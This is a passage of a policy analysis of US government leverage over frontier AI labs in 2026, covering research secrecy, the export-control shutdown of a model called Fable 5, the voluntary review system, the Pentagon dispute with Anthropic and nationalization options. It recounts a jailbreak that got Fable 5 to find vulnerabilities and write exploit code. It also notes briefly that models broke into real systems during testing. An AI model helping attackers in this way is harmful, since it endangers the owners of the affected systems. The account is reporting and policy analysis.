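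The NSA lost in the 1970s because of publicity and its weak legal authority, but both depended on people who wanted to publish and universities that would back them. In 2026 the research belongs to companies that have agreed not to publish it. Geo News reports that the pause has frustrated some AI researchers and cryptographers, but they can't release the work without their employers' permission. The NSA may find it much easier to persuade three companies than a whole academic field.

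### Papers, algorithms and weights

If a lab did want to publish, its main defense would be the First Amendment. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens. Citing national security is not enough to justify one. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The test was whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

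Mark and Scher think a scheme to classify AI research would face this test, and they doubt whether it would survive in court. Their doubts are more convincing because both call classification a sound policy, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

They conclude that the First Amendment protects academic papers and probably protects commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. It probably also protects the algorithms that train and run a model, because people write, read and discuss them. They rely on the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who sued over export rules after writing an encryption program called Snuffle. Courts treated his source code as speech, but the case ended without a binding precedent.

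Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, because nobody discusses a model's trillions of numbers one by one and their purpose is to instruct a machine. Even if the amendment did protect weights, the government could defend a licensing system for releasing models more easily than a ban on a paper, provided that the system had clear standards, prompt decisions and court review. The government would also have to justify each refusal.

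For a lab, this means that the Constitution protects its methods better than its weights, though the methods are probably easier to steal.

Only one court has directly considered the born-secret rule. In 1979 a federal judge blocked *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

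Writing in September 2025, Mark and Scher thought the government lacked hard evidence that AI research could do comparable damage. A working method of breaking encryption in current use would be much better evidence than anything the government had then. But the government weakened its own case on December 2, 2026, when the NSA and two other federal bodies said that the labs' discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. A lawyer opposing a secrecy order would surely quote that statement.

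The First Amendment also offers little protection to a lab that doesn't want to publish. The lab might object to losing foreign staff or to sending every result to the NSA, but those restrictions raise different legal questions from a ban on publication, and the older cases don't settle them.

### What Andreessen says officials told him

The investor Marc Andreessen says Biden administration officials threatened to classify parts of the mathematics behind AI. He and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, met officials in Washington in May 2024. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that the meetings played a key role in his decision to endorse Donald Trump.

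Andreessen has given more than one version of the remark. In July 2024, in what he called a verbatim quotation, he said the officials had boasted of making whole areas of physics vanish in the nuclear era and would "classify any area of math" they thought was leading in a bad direction (Fortune, 2024). By January 2025 his version was milder. In an interview that Mind Matters quotes, he recalled the officials saying only that they would do the same for math or AI "if we need to".

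The evidence for the story is thin. Horowitz, who was there, supports it, but he is hardly an independent witness. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* reports him saying that he and Andreessen met Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. That list does not show who made the remark, and no official appears to have confirmed it publicly. TechCrunch reported that Altman, who had his own dealings with the administration, disputed Andreessen's description of the meetings.

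An official probably did say something like this, since the comparison with nuclear physics is an obvious one. But the remark badly exaggerated what the government could do. Nuclear secrecy rested on an act of Congress, and the Biden administration had no such act for mathematics. Even at its strictest, the secrecy did not make physics vanish, as the foreign papers on laser fusion show. The remark, if reported accurately, was also about regulating AI in general, not about responding to foreign spies.

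Two years later, under the president Andreessen had endorsed, the NSA asked the labs to stop working on an area of math. This was the closest thing to what he had feared.

### Inside a lab with secrets

Requiring clearances would divide a lab's staff. Geo News reports that the government could classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and then forbid them to look at it. Labs would have to seek exemptions or restrict important research to American staff. So many frontier researchers were born abroad that, although some have become citizens, applying the same rule to all frontier research would be drastic. Aschenbrenner's proposal to move that research into SCIFs would have this effect on a lab's central work.

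Secrecy also causes delays. One of the sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates China's models were only 90 days behind America's. If both figures are right, a few pauses like this could erase the American lead in the fields they cover. The security expert Christopher Soghoian thinks the NSA's effort is bound to fail, since foreign companies will do the research that Americans can't. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that limiting the search for flaws could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

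There is a decent case, though, for keeping an attack on encryption secret until most people have moved to newer standards, because doing so could prevent a lot of harm. Standards without these weaknesses already exist, and Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. Most AI research has no comparable replacement, so it is much harder to say when secrecy about a powerful training method should end.

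Outside safety researchers would probably lose the most. They depend on published papers, access to models and conversations with people in the labs. If the government classified the methods behind the best models, a university researcher would need a clearance to study them and permission to publish the findings. Others would have to work on older or weaker models, and the public would hear fewer independent warnings about the newest ones. Outside researchers already lack important details about the government's classified test of new models' hacking skills, according to Techdirt.

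### Would an intrusion make secrecy more likely?

If a foreign government such as China has already stolen a lab's training method, classifying the method would not undo the theft. Classification might still keep the method from criminals and other countries, but it would also keep it from American researchers who could have used it, so officials would gain fairly little.

The argument for secrecy is stronger for a lab's future research. VandeHei reports that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the labs' work on encryption and build on it. The possibility of theft was therefore a reason for secrecy before anyone had publicly confirmed one. If one of those labs then reported a foreign intruder in its research network, the officials who wanted clearances and a first look at results would have a much better argument. An intrusion probably makes secrecy more likely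 in cryptography, and perhaps in other fields with direct military uses.

Reporting an intrusion would do less to bring secrecy to AI research in general, because it would not give the government the legal power it lacks to classify that research. Congress would have to pass a law, or the lab would have to agree. Classification also doesn't keep hackers out by itself. Officials could press for the measures that do, such as guarded buildings and isolated networks, without classifying anything.

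If a lab reported an intrusion, the government would most likely classify information about the intrusion itself. What the NSA knows about a foreign hacking group is usually classified, and the government can easily classify its own analysis of what the group took. To receive this information, a lab would need a few employees with security clearances, who could not share it with most of their colleagues. The security team might then find it awkward to explain why it was cutting off people's access, but the lab's research notes would still belong to the lab. A lab could prepare by getting several of its security staff cleared before an intrusion and keeping them separate from the researchers whose work it hoped to publish.

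## Government access and control over release

Besides making research secret, the government can limit who may use a finished model. It did this to Anthropic in June 2026, about a day after officials heard of a security flaw. This is the closest public test of whether a security report leads to government control.

### From a jailbreak to a shutdown

Anthropic launched two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to trusted organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

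Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into giving help that its safeguards are meant to refuse (a jailbreak), and promptly told Anthropic. Word of the flaw reached the White House partly by accident, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models.

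That version comes from two people familiar with Amazon. Politico's source said instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning.

On Friday, June 12, the government told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source at the company told Axios that the call came at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes. The deadline passed, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.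 Its older models kept running.

The flaw seems to have been minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to point out some software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with what the report contained. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system would normally ask.

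### How access came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without a deal. On June 26 the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and, according to the letter Tech Policy Press quotes, to their foreign employees. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

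The government has given few details of what it got in return. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). In his June 30 letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he told the company that a license was "no longer required".

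Anthropic was more specific. It had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, and this one blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The price was that Fable 5 would refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company also made four commitments to the government:

- **Early access.** Officials can test its most capable models, and the safeguards on them, before a broad release. Anthropic's own engineers will work alongside them.
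- **Faster warnings.** Anthropic will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on threats before it publishes them.
- **Joint research.** The company will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and supply computing power for them.
- **A common standard.** It will work with officials and competitors on voluntary rules for security and testing.

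Anthropic says that some of these commitments continue work it was already doing and others are new, so it is hard to tell which ones the government insisted on. Either way, they matter more for a lab's independence than the 18-day shutdown did, because the promise of early access has no end date.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to rate the severity of jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Nobody had agreed on such a scale before June, so officials who heard about a jailbreak had no standard way to tell whether it was trivial or disastrous.

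### A letter to one company

The government acted through an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export rules, can use such a letter to tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a license for a particular item. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public comment. The bureau had already used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

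The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country. The rule covers people on temporary work visas but not permanent residents.

Lawyers disagree about whether the order was legal. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, objects mainly that using a model is not the same as receiving it. Somebody who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could reply that access amounts to release because it makes distillation possible. But the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software even though a skilled engineer can sometimes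 reconstruct the source code from it, so it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access a release.

The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners. The rules exempt software that is already widely available, and Fable 5 arguably fit that description after three days on the market.

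In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks the export rules gave it at least a plausible framework, since they cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of what a model writes about cyberattacks might qualify. But he points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law clearly covered it already. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group on AI and law, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

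None of this helped Anthropic much at the time. It said it disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours. Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23, and the controls ended a week later. A lab facing a similar letter might have an excellent case and still lose weeks of revenue before a judge heard it.

The letter's weak point would matter less after an intrusion. Rozenshtein thinks export controls apply most clearly to model weights, because the weights are the technology itself. If a foreign government tried to steal them, officials could require a license before any foreign employee handled them, and the argument about chatbot users would be irrelevant. He warns that such a rule could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

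### What the two sides dispute

The most important dispute for this question is whether a foreign power was involved. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor relied on anonymous sources and could not establish the basis for the suspicion. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in its talks with the company, and that Anthropic bars the use of its products from within China.

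Both statements could be true, because officials may have had intelligence they did not want to share. It would still be strange for officials to ask a company to fix a security problem without telling the company that a hostile state was exploiting it. The suspicion, even if correct, was about outsiders misusing a product, and nobody had alleged that China was inside Anthropic's network.

The two sides had also been quarreling over who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off the company's access when the government asked. Other reports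 identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

According to the Post, this damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic, and the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. If so, Amazon's warning gave officials an occasion to do what some of them already wanted. If the same warning had been about a company they trusted, officials might have resolved it by calling the company and having it patch the problem.

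The accounts of the final calls differ mostly on who was being unreasonable. David Sacks, who was still advising the administration, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order after he refused. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to work with them, and that Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision. An official told Axios that hours of talks early on Friday had failed to persuade Anthropic. A source on the company's side said that Anthropic had no warning of a national security threat before the 1 p.m. call and was given no details of one during it. Anthropic said that night that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

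The accounts agree on more than they seem to. Anthropic knew about the jailbreak from Amazon, and Amodei argued on the calls that it was narrow. So he probably did decline to pull the model, and he probably didn't know what had alarmed the officials. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. This may be partly an excuse, but it suggests that Anthropic was hurt more by the argument over the flaw's seriousness than by the flaw itself.

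Kessler later denied that Amazon's call was the basis for the order. He told the House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and cited the Commerce Department's testing center as the place where such evaluations happen. Anthropic says that researchers from the same center tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the center changed its mind or the officials who wrote the letter gave its view little weight.

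An answer like Kessler's would also be hard to challenge under the 2015 sharing act, which doesn't restrict officials' own assessments.

### The voluntary system

The order against Anthropic came ten days after President Trump set up a system that was supposed to be voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order he signed on June 2, directs officials to write a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order says that none of this authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting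 requirement".

That sentence was a response to lobbying. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. After calls from Sacks and other technology leaders, the White House canceled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, says that one objection was that voluntary review could turn into licensing. The labs welcomed the final version. Altman said it "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step.

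OpenAI released the next major model, GPT-5.6, on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, but only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had changed its plan for an open launch at the government's request. OpenAI added that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default" (RANE, 2026). The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and GPT-5.6 came out the next day. Later that month, Google said it too had given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release.

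Officials finished the framework for these reviews by their August 1 deadline and then declined to publish it. The White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On August 4, officials went through it in Washington with a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Three sources told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (Axios, 2026, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

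The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. In September the government handed over 132 pages. These revealed the framework only "very partly", Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government refused in early November to produce the key records, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

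### Is this licensing?

On paper, the executive order does not require AI labs to submit their models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have required this without authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress. Courts would quickly block a permit system without that authority. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, and nothing in the order would have stopped it from refusing.

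However, a lab that refused would have known what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. One person familiar with the matter told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime", and predicted that companies would not dare to defy the White House. An administration official told the same reporters that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government before release. In July, Congressman Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order.

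Critics with different politics have reached the same conclusion. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says the president now decides what standards the best models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. It worries that he could use this power to favor political friends, for instance by giving one party a new model before an election. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the system "de facto involuntary licensing". Its main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a lab has to do to get approval.

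They are right about the summer of 2026, at least for the most capable models. The government decided when two of them could reach the public, and it had a penalty ready for a lab that released one without permission. But ordinary licensing would also protect a lab through published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime because officials acted arbitrarily and only after the release. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, described it to CyberScoop as ad hoc and transactional.

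Many of these critics don't object to the power itself. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and Amodei argued for this in an essay days before the letter arrived. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard way to evaluate models and of any remedy between doing nothing and an emergency order. A lab that fears this kind of control might therefore be better off with a licensing law than without one.

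Tillipman expects most of the pressure to come from government contracts. An agency could give a higher score to a bidder whose model has gone through the review. It could later refuse to consider any bidder whose model hasn't, and big contractors could demand the same from the labs that supply them. A program for approving cloud services similarly began as guidance and became a condition of selling to the government. Pressure through contracts doesn't require anyone to be angry at a particular lab, and it would probably continue even if a court ruled against the use of export controls.

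### What the case suggests about an intrusion

The Fable 5 case shows that officials can use existing law to take a lab's best product off the market in a day, on evidence that independent experts find weak. Since June 2026, a lab's lawyers can no longer call this unlikely.

But this case differs from a lab reporting a state intrusion, partly because the information came from another company. Anthropic did not choose when the government heard about the flaw or how serious it sounded, and by the time Amodei was on the phone, he was arguing with people who had already made up their minds. A lab that reports its own break-in can describe the damage accurately and say what it has done about it, though that might not be enough.

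A jailbreak is also a problem that a company can solve by withdrawing the model, since hackers lose the model's help as soon as it is switched off. If a foreign service has copied the weights, switching off the American version leaves the stolen copy running and deprives American defenders of the model. Officials would therefore have less reason to respond to a theft by stopping sales. They might have more reason to hold back the lab's next model until its network was clean, particularly if they thought the intruder was still inside.

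The administration was already hostile to Anthropic. It had blacklisted the company after a dispute with the Pentagon, and Sacks had accused Anthropic of scaring people about AI to shape regulation in its own favor. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the order, but Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out.

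GPT-5.6 gives a rough idea of how much a lab's relations with the administration mattered. OpenAI got on much better with the administration than Anthropic did, and it received a request, while Anthropic had received an order with criminal penalties. OpenAI also never had to withdraw a model that people were already using. Yet the public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 after its limited release, compared with the 18 days that Fable 5 was unavailable. Friendlier relations seem to have changed how the government used its power more than whether it used it. However, two models are a small sample, and OpenAI may have agreed so readily because of what had just happened to Anthropic.

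In both cases the government controlled the lab's product but did not take over its security, research or shares. Anthropic regained control of its product.

### Whether labs have become less open

Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, warned in June that the order could discourage labs from being transparent with the government about their models, Nolan reports. His concern was reasonable. Anthropic says it told officials about the launch in advance more than once, but this openness did not protect it.

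The public evidence since then mostly goes against Murphy's warning. Anthropic promised to tell the government more than before, including about jailbreaks, which had got it into trouble. OpenAI and Google showed officials new models before release. But these actions are poor tests of the warning, because Anthropic wanted its model back and the others wanted to avoid the same treatment. A company that has to hand over a model can still become more careful about volunteering bad news.

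Two later episodes are better tests, and in both Anthropic came forward even though the June order had hurt it. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during testing, only weeks after it lost both of its newest products over a much smaller problem. By December Anthropic and OpenAI had promptly reported weaknesses they had found in encryption, though they must have known that the security agencies would want a say in what happened next.

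This evidence is incomplete because the public sees only what labs disclose. Outsiders could not tell if a lab's lawyers now edited every message to the Commerce Department, or if its engineers had stopped mentioning half-understood problems to their contacts at the testing center. The effect may also be stronger on third parties. Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched", according to Herrera and Nolan, and the next cloud provider that finds a flaw in a partner's model may be more careful about whom it tells. Anthropic has since opened a program for outside researchers to report jailbreaks in Fable 5 directly to the company.

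The most likely change is that labs would report later. The government complained that Anthropic argued when it should have been fixing the flaw, so a sensible lab would want a fix ready before it called anyone. That might delay a jailbreak report by a few days. When a foreign intelligence service is in the network, those few days are when investigators have the best chance of watching the intruder and working out what it has taken.

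## Nationalization and its weaker forms

When the government forced Fable 5 off the market, Anthropic kept its owners, managers and staff. Under nationalization, the government would take the company itself, or at least its most important assets. Officials have several ways to control a lab without owning all of it, and each depends on a different legal power.

| Step | What changes for the lab | Main US legal power | Main limit |
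|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | It must tell officials about its models and security | Defense Production Act, or a new law | Officials gain information, not control |
| Priority contract | It must fill the government's orders first | Defense Production Act | The order must serve national defense |
| Government shareholding | The state becomes a part owner | A deal, usually for money or a permit | No general power to demand shares |
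| Imposed managers | Officials replace or overrule its leaders | A special law, or the company's consent | No such law for AI labs |
| Full ownership | The state takes the company or its assets | An act of Congress | The government must pay for what it takes |

### What the president can order

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War and must periodically renew most of it. The act lets the government demand information from industry. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. His order also covered how they protected their model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a president could issue a similar one without a new law.

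Officials can also use the act to make a company fill defense orders before its other orders. Willful refusal is a crime, though the maximum penalty is only a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Officials might order computing time from a lab, or copies of a model for the military. But the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. A lab could argue that a model without its usual restrictions is a different product. No court seems to have decided whether that argument works for AI.

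The original act also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that part expire in 1953. A less famous power, from the 1948 draft law, is still in force. It lets the president take over and run a company's plant if the company refuses a priority order for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. A general-purpose chatbot hardly fits that description, though a model built for the military might. Because the power depends on a refusal, a lab that reported an intrusion and kept filling its military orders would face little risk from it.

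The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, and block dealings with them, once he declares an emergency over a foreign threat. After an intrusion, he could easily use the law against the hackers and the companies that helped them, but using it against the lab that was hacked would be much harder. Some labs have foreign investors, and an aggressive government lawyer might argue that this is enough of a foreign interest for the law to apply. But the law allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only from foreigners who took part.

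### The steel mills and the bill

In April 1952 President Truman expected a strike to stop steel production during the Korean War, so he ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers stayed on and ran the mills for the government. Less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. It held that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave the president this power, even during a war.

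A president who seized a lab because China had broken into it would face the same objection. But the government held the steel mills for most of the time before the ruling, and a few weeks would be long enough to copy a lab's weights and research notes. The ruling also doesn't protect a lab from Congress, which, after a frightening theft, might well pass the law that Truman lacked.

Even then, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay fair compensation, which normally means the market price. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, put OpenAI's value at $850 billion in June, close to a year of American military spending. The government might have to pay even if it took only the lab's secrets, since the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the same amendment.

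The duty to pay doesn't stop a determined Congress, and the government would owe less if the theft had already ruined the company's value. The duty's main effect is probably to push officials toward other kinds of control. The government usually owes a company nothing when regulation makes it less valuable, so regulating a lab costs far less than buying it.

The government has usually been able to choose a company's managers only under a special law or when the company was in trouble. In 2008 Congress gave a regulator stronger powers over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and weeks later the regulator took control of both and replaced their chief executives. The next year the White House made General Motors' chief executive leave as part of the company's rescue. No comparable law covers AI labs. But a lab that asked the government for billions of dollars to rebuild its data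 centers after a theft would be in a weak position to refuse conditions.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government came closest to compelling a lab in February 2026. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts that August in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then an agreement worth up to $200 million. In the fall of 2025 it told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

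On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the second threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security, not a danger to it.

Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth soon announced the label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any with Anthropic. He never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether the courts would have allowed it.

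Congress created this power in 2010 to address the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive military system, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions mentioned foreign intelligence services and terrorists. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from those systems, but it doesn't let him ban every military contractor from dealing with that supplier.

The Pentagon's entire written case was a four-page memo, dated one business day after Hegseth's announcement. According to the memo, Anthropic might disable or change Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access a model after delivery, and the government did not rebut that evidence. Officials then argued that the company might poison a future update. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the memo's author emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close"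 to a deal.

On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, and that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Anthropic had also invoked the 1952 steel ruling against Trump's order to the agencies, but lost that claim because it had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his powers. The steel ruling therefore seems to protect a lab's property better than its government business. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the government was likely to fight Lin's decision.

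A month later the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result about a second label, which the Pentagon had issued under a different law. The judges found, two to one, that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work.

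Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

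The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) excerpts an April order in which the appeals court identified Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the label, which had nothing to do with foreign hackers.

But a lab with Chinese hackers in its network would fit the law's definition much better than Anthropic did, because the hackers would be a real adversary and might have tampered with a model that the military uses. If the lab reported them, the Pentagon would have far better evidence for a label than it had against Anthropic. This is a real risk of reporting, at least for a lab that sells to the military. A labeled lab would lose contracts, and perhaps a great deal of money, but the government would not be running it. Anthropic told Lin's court that the measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion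 dollars, but in April the appeals court described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

A lab could reduce this risk by showing that the intruders had not changed the models it supplied. The military and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before using it. The 2010 law requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and retesting the models would be an obvious alternative.

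### Trump's interest in owning shares

On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI would donate shares to the government under a plan for a "Public Wealth Fund", while Anthropic stayed out. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to have half. Stan notes that no legal mechanism existed for Trump's plan, though his administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM.

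Altman then suggested that each leading AI company give the government a 5% stake, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). At Stan's valuation, 5% of OpenAI would be worth about $42 billion. Trump's stated reason was to let the public share in the wealth from AI (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). He did not present it as a way to protect the labs from spies.

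A 5% holding of ordinary shares wouldn't let officials run a lab, but the terms of a stake could matter more than its size. When a Japanese company bought US Steel in 2025, the US government received a single "golden share", which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. If a stake in a lab came with a seat on the board, the government would probably learn of a serious intrusion whether or not the executives wanted to report it.

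A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn also refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review treats this as a sign of contingency planning, not an immediate plan. That seems right, since a phrase in a draft gives nobody any power. The phrase came from concern about what AI might become able to do. Like the Pentagon dispute and the proposals for public shares, it did not begin with a lab reporting an intrusion.

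### Soft nationalization

In 2024, some AI governance researchers responded to Aschenbrenner's forecast of The Project by predicting "soft nationalization" instead. The government would gradually add controls to labs that stay privately owned.

The researchers proposed thirteen sets of controls that officials could combine. The mildest are duties to report large training runs or major customers. Stronger ones include government staff who work permanently inside a lab, as inspectors do at nuclear plants, and official approval before a lab trains a model above a certain size. The strongest would have officials sit on the board or choose the executives. The researchers thought the government could satisfy its security concerns in nearly every scenario with some mixture of these controls, and would take full ownership only as a last resort.

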